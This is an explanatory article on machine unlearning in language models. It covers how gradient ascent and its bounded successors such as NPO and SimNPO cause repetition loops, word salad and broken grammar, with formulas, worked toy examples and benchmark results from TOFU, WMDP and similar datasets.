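# Gibberish, Repetition and Broken Grammar in Language Models After Unlearning

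## Unlearning and the broken text it can cause

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data or facts. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a few labels. Since about 2023 they have also applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Some of the motives are legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

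Unlearning often damages more than the knowledge it is meant to remove. Afterwards, a model may repeat one word until it reaches its length limit, string together unconnected fragments, or write ungrammatical sentences. Some models do this only when asked about the deleted subject, while others do it on every question.

### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At step $t$, given a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ written so far, a model with parameters $\theta$ computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. We write $p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability of token $w$. A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution, and the program appends it to the text and uses the longer text as input for the next step. Generation stops when the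 model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually with restrictions. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution before the draw. For instance, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, tested unlearned models at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9 and top-k 5, and capped answers at 128 tokens. The decoding rule affects what damaged output looks like. When the distribution is nearly flat, unrestricted sampling gives a new random token at each step, whereas greedy decoding takes whichever token is slightly more probable and may take it again at the next step.

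A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so one bad token can spoil the rest of the text. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the first token of an answer half of the total weight in its training objective, because a wrong first token prevents the model from writing the rest of the intended answer.

Training works differently from writing. The model receives a correct text, and at every position the training procedure raises the probability of the token that really comes next. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood, here averaged over the $T$ tokens of a text:

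$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Many unlearning methods reverse normal training by raising the loss on the text to be forgotten. Gradient ascent is the simplest of these methods. The loss is a poor guide to what the model will write, because it measures how well the model predicts a given text, not what the model generates. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) found that the loss on harmful examples rose to 60 and above after about 200 training batches, but the model still wrote readable harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it wrote nothing but whitespace.

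Two further quantities recur in this field. The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w \in V} p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is largest when every token is equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size: about 10.4 for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments. (A loss of 60 is thus far worse than blind guessing.)

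Perplexity (PPL) concerns a particular text and not the whole distribution. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If each token had probability 0.8, the perplexity would be 1.25. When a model repeats itself and assigns high probability to each repeated token, the repetitive text has very low perplexity under that model, which limits perplexity as a test of fluency.

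### What unlearning is meant to achieve

An unlearning task starts from a forget set, which contains examples whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples used to preserve everything else. A forget prompt is a question about the content to be forgotten, and an unrelated prompt is a question that has nothing to do with it.

The usual standard for success is the retrained model, a model trained from the start without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the task as a minimisation. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of the retrained model and $D$ some measure of distance between distributions. Unlearning then looks for

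$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that a given method can reach. Two demands follow. The unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set, and it should answer everything else as well as before.

Retraining gives the ideal result but costs too much for large models. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Early work on smaller models did aim to match retraining exactly, according to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026). One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models that used the deleted data. Developers have to plan for this before training begins and store many sub-models, so SISA is of little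 help with a large language model that already exists. Approximate methods therefore start from the finished model and adjust it.

Researchers compare these methods on a handful of public benchmarks:

- TOFU contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each author.
- KnowUnDo contains questions and answers on sensitive content, which GPT-4 generated to imitate real cases of private and copyrighted material.
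- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure hazardous knowledge.
- MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter texts, and checks six properties that an unlearned model should have.
- RWKU targets what models already know about prominent real people.

All but RWKU and KnowUnDo appear in two 2026 papers, *Beyond Forgetting* and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November).

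Only some benchmarks make it practical to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the targeted material. With TOFU, KnowUnDo and MUSE, researchers first fine-tune a model on the material, which means training it a little further, and then try to remove part of it. They can produce the retrained model by repeating the fine-tuning without that part, which takes little compute. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge from the original training run, which is impractical to repeat for a comparison.

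### Broken text beside the fluent alternative

The table shows three kinds of damaged text alongside a retrained model's answer. The loop and the retrained model's answer come from Lu and colleagues, the word salad from Peleg and colleagues, and the broken grammar from Xu and colleagues.

| Kind of text | Output | Model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | "keen keen keen keen" and so on | A collapsed Llama 2; a TOFU question about which book by the fictitious author Edward Patrick Sullivan best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist |
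| Word salad | "201 on in what answer was next in the year" | Llama 3.2 after unlearning the Challenger disaster; a question about which carmaker produces the Challenger |
| Broken grammar | "Besides the at at the Venice Lux at at the 2018" | Llama 2 after gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set; a question about a fictitious writer's award nominations |
| Fluent wrong answer | "most apparent in Sullivan's book 'The X-Ray of Shadows'" | The retrained Llama 2; the same question as for the loop |

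The correct title in the dataset is *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The retrained model was not trained on this title, so it made up a book to match the profession in the question, as language models commonly do when they lack a fact. The answer would look normal to a reader who did not know the dataset.

The word salad and the broken grammar were both responses to questions about material the model was supposed to retain. The word salad came from a model trained with representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes internal activations on text to be forgotten towards a random vector. When Peleg and colleagues wrote "challenger" without its capital letter, the same model correctly answered "Dodge". The damage therefore depended on a single token rather than on the subject of the question.

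### Undamaged models loop too

Language models can fall into repetition without any unlearning. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues described this in ordinary models, especially under decoding rules that favour the most probable text, and called it text degeneration. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, a paper on models that transcribe scanned documents, summarise the mechanism as self-reinforcement. Each time a phrase recurs, it becomes more likely to recur again, until one token or phrase dominates the probability distribution. The model then never produces its end token, and the loop runs to the length limit. Proposed causes include the decoding rule, repetition in the training data and circuits inside the network that copy earlier patterns, and Cardoso and colleagues conclude that these interact.

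Further training can reduce the problem. Cardoso and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, with looping outputs as the rejected answers. This cut the rate of degeneration by up to 87.6%.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, measured how common loops are in current models. They generated 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each of sixteen open-weight models in four families, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The prompts were short, had no topic (one was "Actually,") and omitted the chat template, the markers that normally frame a user's message. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the output. By this rule, 6.8% of all generations were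 degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for the DeepSeek models to 10.3% for the Qwen models.

That figure should not be used as a background rate for unlearning experiments. The loops that Kwon and Zou found began on average about 3,000 characters into a DeepSeek text and more than 6,000 into a Qwen or GPT-OSS text, and the repeated phrase was often a well-formed sentence, such as a polite sign-off. Tests of unlearning usually ask a short question inside a chat template and read a short answer. Under these conditions, undamaged models almost never produce broken text. Peleg and colleagues, who capped answers at 50 tokens, recorded a gibberish rate (the share of answers that a judge marks as incoherent) of 0.4% for the original Llama 3.2 on their forget prompts and 0.2% for Ministral 3. A loop that starts in the first few words of a short answer is therefore good evidence of damage.

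### Whether nonsense on a forget prompt is a failure

Researchers agree that broken text on unrelated prompts is a defect. They disagree about forget prompts.

Yao and colleagues at ByteDance argued in 2023 that nonsense output can be acceptable after unlearning. They assumed a developer who has examples of harmful answers but little computing power, no money to pay people to write good answers and no other model to generate them. In their view, such a developer should first stop the harm, because one harmful answer among hundreds may lose a user's trust at once, however good the others are. Whitespace and random characters are enough for that purpose. They stated that their goal differed from matching a retrained model, and they accepted unreadable output for copyrighted material. But they required outputs on normal prompts to stay close to the original model's, and when gradient ascent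 left a model answering a trivia question with "Answer:" over and over, they labelled it a failed case.

TOFU's forget quality score compares the unlearned model with one retrained without data on the forgotten authors, and such a model writes normally. Lu and colleagues looked for gibberish in the retrained model's answers to the TOFU forget prompts and found none. By this measure, a model that loops on a forget prompt fails, as does one that still recites the right answer. Xu and colleagues also rule out gibberish, by requiring answers on a forgotten subject to be relevant to the question, fluent and free of the deleted facts.

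Peleg and colleagues are stricter still. They call gibberish and harmful hallucination on forget prompts "unacceptable from an ethical and legal perspective" and want the model to refuse instead, with a reply such as "I am unable to verify this information." Their benchmark covers real events and real people, and one unlearned model answered a question about a famous singer with invented allegations of child abuse.

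This objection applies to the retrained standard as well as to nonsense. A retrained model asked about a missing fact tends to make something up, which is harmless when the subject is a fictional author but can defame a living person. Yao and colleagues raised a related worry in 2023 when they criticised a method for removing knowledge of Harry Potter that left a model describing him as an actor, writer or director. They held that no answer is better than a wrong one. Lu and colleagues object to refusals because a fixed phrase makes it obvious which data owners asked for deletion. Gibberish that appears on only one subject reveals the deletion in the same way.

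Developers have less reason to tolerate nonsense from an unlearned model now that fluent alternatives are easier to produce. Xu and colleagues had a language model write vague but fluent replacement answers for a whole forget set for about $0.42. Peleg and colleagues took their refusal from the original model's replies to questions about things that do not exist. The choice between a refusal and a plausible answer depends on the purpose of the deletion. Ren and colleagues separate methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress its expression, and suggest that data protection law may require removal while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. A refusal has no drawback for such a filter, since the developer has no reason to hide that the subject is off limits. Someone whose personal data has been erased may prefer that the model not reveal this, and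 may also object to false details in place of the data.

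## How gradient ascent breaks text generation

Gradient ascent (GA) raises the loss on the forget set to try to undo what the model learned when training lowered it. The method takes little compute and needs only the forget set. But it has no natural stopping point, which causes much of the damage to the model's writing.

### A loss without a floor

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write gradient ascent as a quantity to minimise over the forget set $D_F$:

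$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign flipped. Because $y$ is a whole answer, $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each training step acts on all of them.

The ordinary training loss cannot go below zero, which it reaches when the model gives the right token a probability of 1. Gradient ascent flips the sign of this loss, and the flipped loss has no minimum at which training would stop. The prediction loss on a token is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it rises by another 2.3 each time the probability falls by a factor of ten.

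An open-ended loss would do little harm if the training signal faded along the way. A short calculation shows that it does not. Let $z_w$ be the score, or logit, of token $w$, which the softmax function turns into a probability:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

For the target token $y$ this gives $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_w} = -p_w \quad (w \neq y)$$

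If we could adjust the logits directly, one step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ would change them as follows:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_w \leftarrow z_w + \eta\, p_w$$

Ordinary training uses the same expressions with the signs reversed, so the push $1 - p_y$ shrinks as the model learns the token and training stabilizes on its own. Under gradient ascent, the push grows as the model forgets, then stays close to its maximum of 1. Gradient ascent therefore pushes harder on an answer the model forgot many steps ago than on one it still partly remembers.

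Zhang and colleagues work out the consequence for a simple linear classifier. Once it has stopped predicting the target class, each step still moves the weights for that class by a roughly constant amount, so the classifier's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. They consider some divergence necessary, since unlearning has to move the model away from where it was, and object to the speed. (Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their bounded relative of gradient ascent, and they prove that it diverges far more slowly.)

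The gradient is smallest at the start of unlearning. A model that has memorised the forget set gives the set's tokens probabilities near 1, so $1 - p_y$ is close to zero. According to *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), leaving this point is hard without an accelerated optimiser such as AdamW. AdamW rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients still produce steps of normal size.

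### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the forget set contains the sentence "The author was born in Kuwait". After "born in", the model starts with logits of 4 for "Kuwait", 2 for "Cairo" and 0 for "purple". The table shows the update rule above applied with a step size of 2.

| Update | "Kuwait" (target) | "Cairo" | "purple" | Loss on "Kuwait" | Push on its logit |
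|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.661 | 0.314 | 0.025 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.619 | 0.028 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.944 | 0.013 | 3.15 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 6.90 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 10.89 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 | 14.89 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the lost probability goes to "Cairo". The update raises every other token in proportion to the probability it already has, so "Cairo", the runner-up, gains the most, and its lead over the others grows with each update. "Purple" gains a little at first, then loses it.

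After the third update, greedy decoding gives "Cairo", a fluent wrong answer much like what a retrained model might write. The loss is 1.04, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing uniformly among three tokens. Ideally, training would stop there. The later updates don't change the greedy answer, but each of the last three adds about 4 to the loss, because it still lowers the target's logit by 2 and raises its rival's by 2.

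These unnecessary updates harm a real network because its logits come from weights it uses for all text. A step that lowers the probability of "Kuwait" from one in a thousand to one in fifty thousand also changes the model's predictions on other text.

A real model's vocabulary also has far more tokens that can gain the probability the target loses. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses the term "gradient spread" for how gradient ascent raises the scores of all other tokens, when only a few could sensibly replace the target. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, point out that a model can raise its loss either by lowering the target's logit or by raising the logits of unrelated tokens. They found that the entropy of the first answer token dropped sharply after gradient-ascent methods, so the models were very confident in useless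 predictions, as in the last rows of the table.

Boosting unrelated tokens may be part of why the output so often repeats. Raising one token's score in every context raises the loss at almost every position in the forget set. A rare token works especially well because it is seldom the correct next token, so gradient ascent seldom pushes its score down. Gu and colleagues saw repeated rare tokens in answers to forget questions, but this explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and no experiment described here isolates this effect.

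### Why grammar suffers along with the facts

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in an answer, even though most of the words don't contain the information to be removed. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City. The answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", continues with the date of birth and ends with the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Only 3 of its 22 words are the name. The other 19 include "the", "of", "in" and "is", which the model needs to write other sentences.

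Yao and colleagues noted in 2023 that a model can stop giving an unwanted answer either by forgetting the specific content or by losing its general ability to produce coherent text. The loss rises in both cases, so increasing it does not favor the harmless one.

Recent measurements suggest that the harmful one often comes first. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 and examined the answers to questions about the authors' full names. They divided the tokens into keywords, meaning the names themselves, and template tokens, meaning the stock phrasing around them. They then compared the average loss on the two groups:

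$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio climbed steadily during unlearning, so the method suppressed the template more than the name. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the rigid form of the data. The name questions all follow nearly the same pattern, as do their answers, so the updates concentrate on the shared phrasing. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning, the ratio went to about 1, which supports the explanation.

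They also tested whether the model had forgotten the names. They asked the usual question but supplied the start of the answer, up to the word "is", so that the model had only to add the name. It gave the exact name about 90% of the time, more often than when it had to write the whole sentence. The forget set had only ten authors, so this figure rests on very few questions. Still, it casts doubt on treating broken text as a sign of successful forgetting, since a model that fails to answer may only be unable to begin the sentence.

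### The course of a collapse

Zhang and colleagues introduced the term catastrophic collapse for what happens when gradient ascent continues. Their main demonstration used Llama-2-7B-chat and the TOFU task Forget05, which removes 10 of the 200 fictitious authors. They trained for ten epochs on the forget set with AdamW, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The forget set has 200 question-and-answer pairs, so the whole run takes only about 60 updates.

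The experiments tracked two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines performance on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Forget quality is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

Utility fell quickly to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, because a model that writes nonsense resembles the retrained model even less than the original did. The unlearned model also moved rapidly away from the original in KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang and colleagues measured this on questions about the real world, unrelated to the deleted authors. Once the divergence was large, the model produced gibberish.

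Gradient ascent can stop working well after only a few updates. When the task was to remove two authors, its forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then declined drastically. With 10 or 20 authors to remove, its forget quality never reached 0.05. Stopping early could avoid the decline, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when to stop.

Gradient ascent makes newer models collapse too. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, studied unlearning in Llama 3 models using the answer margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely incorrect token. In the three-token example, the margin falls from 2 to about −15. They report that gradient ascent drives the margin towards minus infinity and destroys utility within tens of steps.

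Yao and colleagues first applied gradient ascent alone to OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for about 1,000 batches of harmful questions and answers. The model then responded to one harmful prompt with "httpsbleacherbleacherin". Its output on ordinary prompts was little better. Besides the answer that looped on "Answer:", it responded to a trivia question about an American businessman with "#Aldrich is better known by the name of President Lyndon B. Johnson". That sentence is almost grammatical but makes no sense, so a single run can cause several kinds of damage.

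### What a retain set protects

Most practical versions of gradient ascent add a second term that keeps the model's behaviour on other text. Gradient difference (GradDiff) uses ordinary training for this. In the form given by Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, with $\ell(y \mid x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, it minimises

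$$L_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\left[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

where $D_R$ is the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. An alternative is a KL term, which compares the unlearned model with the original at every position of the retain answers. Yao and colleagues used

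$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_R} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{orig}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Ordinary training raises only the probability of the token that comes next, whereas the KL term keeps the whole distribution close to the original model's, including the probabilities of plausible alternatives. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal text did not preserve performance well and that the KL term worked best. They also advise choosing retain text in the same format as the forget text, because otherwise the model can learn to decide what to write from the prompt's format alone.

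Their copyright experiment shows the effect of the KL term. They trained OPT-1.3B on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then unlearned part of the book with gradient ascent for 1,000 batches. The published results are labeled "GA", but the training settings include the KL term, computed on BookCorpus, a collection of other books. To test the model, they prompted it with 200 characters of text and used greedy decoding.

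When prompted with passages from the novel, the model repeated "Harry" until the output ended. It did this even for passages not used in unlearning, and for a prompt about a giant chessboard in which the name does not appear. The share of distinct tokens in the output fell from 0.83 to 0.007. Two larger models, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2, produced only whitespace and had the same share of distinct tokens.

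After unlearning, the model wrote readable prose when prompted with text from BookCorpus. One continuation includes "she was too afraid to ask him" twice in a row, but the original model repeated "she was too stunned to think" when given the same prompt, so the repetition isn't evidence of damage. A reward model, which scores text quality, gave the continuations similar scores before and after unlearning (−4.91 and −4.78).

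Responses to forget prompts stay broken because neither loss term trains the model to give a good answer to them. The retain term supplies correct text only for retain examples. The forget term only makes the forget text less likely, and whitespace achieves that as well as a sensible reply does. The relative strength of the two terms also favours the damage. On a retain example the corrective push is again $1 - p_y$, so it stays weak while the model predicts the text well and grows only as those predictions get worse. The forget term pushes harder as the model loses the forget text, and it keeps pushing at nearly full strength after the text is gone.

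Overlap between the forget and retain sets gives forget prompts some indirect protection. Yin and colleagues found that, on a TOFU task, about 44% of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a retain loss preserves answer templates and sentence structure while the forgetting term removes particular facts. Their evidence is that a moderate retain weight improved both forget quality and utility under NPO. In their TOFU runs with gradient ascent, however, forget quality peaked and then collapsed with a retain loss much as it did without one.

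Adding a KL term or a retain set has limits too in protecting a model's answers to unrelated prompts. After Yao and colleagues unlearned harmful answers from Llama 2 with the KL term in place, the model answered many harmful prompts with an endless "textttexttt", a fragment of a typesetting command. The same string also appeared at the end of otherwise normal answers, including one about vaccines. According to *LUME* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, GradDiff's performance on other data depends on the size of the retain set, and the model can generalise poorly to new examples.

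Gu and colleagues found far worse damage in a model trained with GradDiff to forget hazardous biological knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 58.5 to 42.6. The number of general-knowledge questions it answered correctly in its own words fell from 1,591 to 53, and its score for following instructions fell from 99% to zero. A multiple-choice exam does not measure much of the loss, because a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank four options better than chance.

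Gu and colleagues took this model from a public repository, so its training settings may have been poor. Wang and colleagues found that careful tuning greatly improves older methods of this type and can make them outperform many newer ones. But the failure also occurs elsewhere. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods, including GradDiff, on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the correct token kept a larger margin on the forget set than in a retrained model. The exception was GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model, which pushed the margin below that level only by wrecking the model's general abilities.

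## How bounded and reweighted losses slow the collapse

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has already forgotten. Most of its successors keep the same gradient but multiply it by a weight that shrinks as the model forgets. The best known is negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues derived from a method for training models on human preferences.

### From preferences to forgetting

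Direct preference optimization, the method that Cardoso and colleagues used against loops, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt: a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

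Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive setting called the inverse temperature.

A forget set contains only answers that the model should stop giving. Zhang and colleagues treat each one as a rejected answer without a preferred partner, so they delete the $y_w$ term. Let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the answer's current probability divided by its original one. With a factor of 2 for convenience, the remaining loss is

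$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

At the start $r = 1$, which gives a loss of about 1.39 for $\beta = 1$. The loss approaches zero as the answer becomes less probable, and it can go no lower. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

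$W$ multiplies the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss. Since $W = 1$ when $r = 1$, the first step of NPO is an ordinary gradient-ascent step. Once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, $W$ is about 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ but still about 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ nears zero, $r^\beta$ nears 1 for any $r$, so $W$ also nears 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, the NPO loss is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$, the gradient-ascent loss plus a constant.

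The table repeats the earlier three-token example with the same step size of 2 and adds NPO at $\beta = 1$.

| Update | "Kuwait" under gradient ascent | "Kuwait" under NPO | NPO weight for the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.404 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.038 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.028 | 0.06 |

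Gradient ascent and NPO both make "Cairo" the most probable token by the third update. After the seventh, the loss on "Kuwait" is 14.9 under gradient ascent and 3.6 under NPO, whose updates have nearly stopped.

In a real answer, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the product of all the token probabilities, so $W$ falls much sooner. If each token in a 22-token answer loses a tenth of its probability, $r$ drops to about 0.1 and $W$ to 0.18. The smaller weight protects the model but can end unlearning too early. If the stock phrasing loses probability before the names do, as Yoon and colleagues found, the weight on the whole answer shrinks while the model can still produce the names.

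### What the theorem covers

The proof by Zhang and colleagues that NPO drifts more slowly than gradient ascent concerns a logistic regression classifier with two classes, which plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ trains to unlearn $n$ examples. There are no more examples than input dimensions, and the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in almost unrelated directions. Distance is the change in the classifier's scores on the forget examples. After $t$ steps, it grows as

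$$\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{c\,\eta t}{n}\right)$$

up to constant factors, with $c$ also between fixed constants. Doubling the number of steps therefore doubles the distance for gradient ascent, but late in training it adds only a roughly fixed amount for NPO. Neither distance has an upper limit.

Language models break several of these assumptions. Unlearning one near-orthogonal example hardly affects another, but the answers in TOFU share much of their phrasing and all text passes through the same parameters. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, whereas Zhang and colleagues used AdamW in their language-model experiments. AdamW rescales small gradients, which may partly restore the step size when the weights on all forget examples shrink together. A retain loss helps in that case, because a small $W$ lets the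 retain gradient dominate each step. The theorem also concerns a classifier's scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will write readable text.

The experiments on TOFU support the slower drift. KL divergence from the original model on the forget set grew rapidly under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO. With 10% of the authors to be forgotten, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. It also exceeded 0.05 with 50% and 90% of the authors in the forget set, at a utility above 0.55, after Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 and 12. Sampled answers to forget questions kept the usual sentence patterns but got the facts wrong, much like a retrained model's answers.

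### Taking the original model out of the loss

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO's dependence on the original model causes problems. They measured $W$ during the first epoch on TOFU and found most values near 1, so NPO initially behaves much like gradient ascent and can do much of its damage before the weight falls. Forgetting was also uneven, with a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

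Their alternative, SimNPO, drops $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and divides the answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is usually zero. This loss also has a floor at zero. Since $p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the reciprocal of the perplexity of the forget answer, we can write the weight on the gradient in a simple form:

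$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2}{1 + \mathrm{PPL}^{\beta}}$$

SimNPO therefore gives the forget answer less weight as the model's perplexity on it rises, but the weight falls later than NPO's does at the same $\beta$. In the 22-token example, if the model had memorised the answer, its perplexity would rise only from about 1 to 1.11, and the second factor would still be 0.95.

Fan and colleagues used SimNPO and NPO to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama 2. SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and NPO scored 0.79. Utility was almost equal, at 0.58 for SimNPO and 0.57 for NPO, down from 0.62 before unlearning. Some NPO answers repeated text, while SimNPO's answers were closer to those of the retrained model.

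*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, reports that models trained with SimNPO often end up far from the original and lose much of their utility even with a retain loss. It attributes this to the lack of any term that limits the distance. In tests by Gu and colleagues on hazardous biology, SimNPO's effect differed greatly between models. The number of general-knowledge questions answered correctly fell from 1,591 to 1,332 for the open-weight model Zephyr and from 1,720 to 39 for Llama 3.

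### Weights for single tokens

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, offer a way to see which updates cause the damage. Their gradient effect, or G-effect, is the dot product of two gradients at training step $t$:

$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta R(D;\theta^{(t)})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L_u(D_F;\theta^{(t)})$$

$L_u$ is the unlearning loss and $R(D;\theta)$ is the ordinary prediction loss on some dataset $D$. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of $L_u$, so a negative value means the step raises the prediction loss on $D$. A good method should give strongly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or above on all other data.

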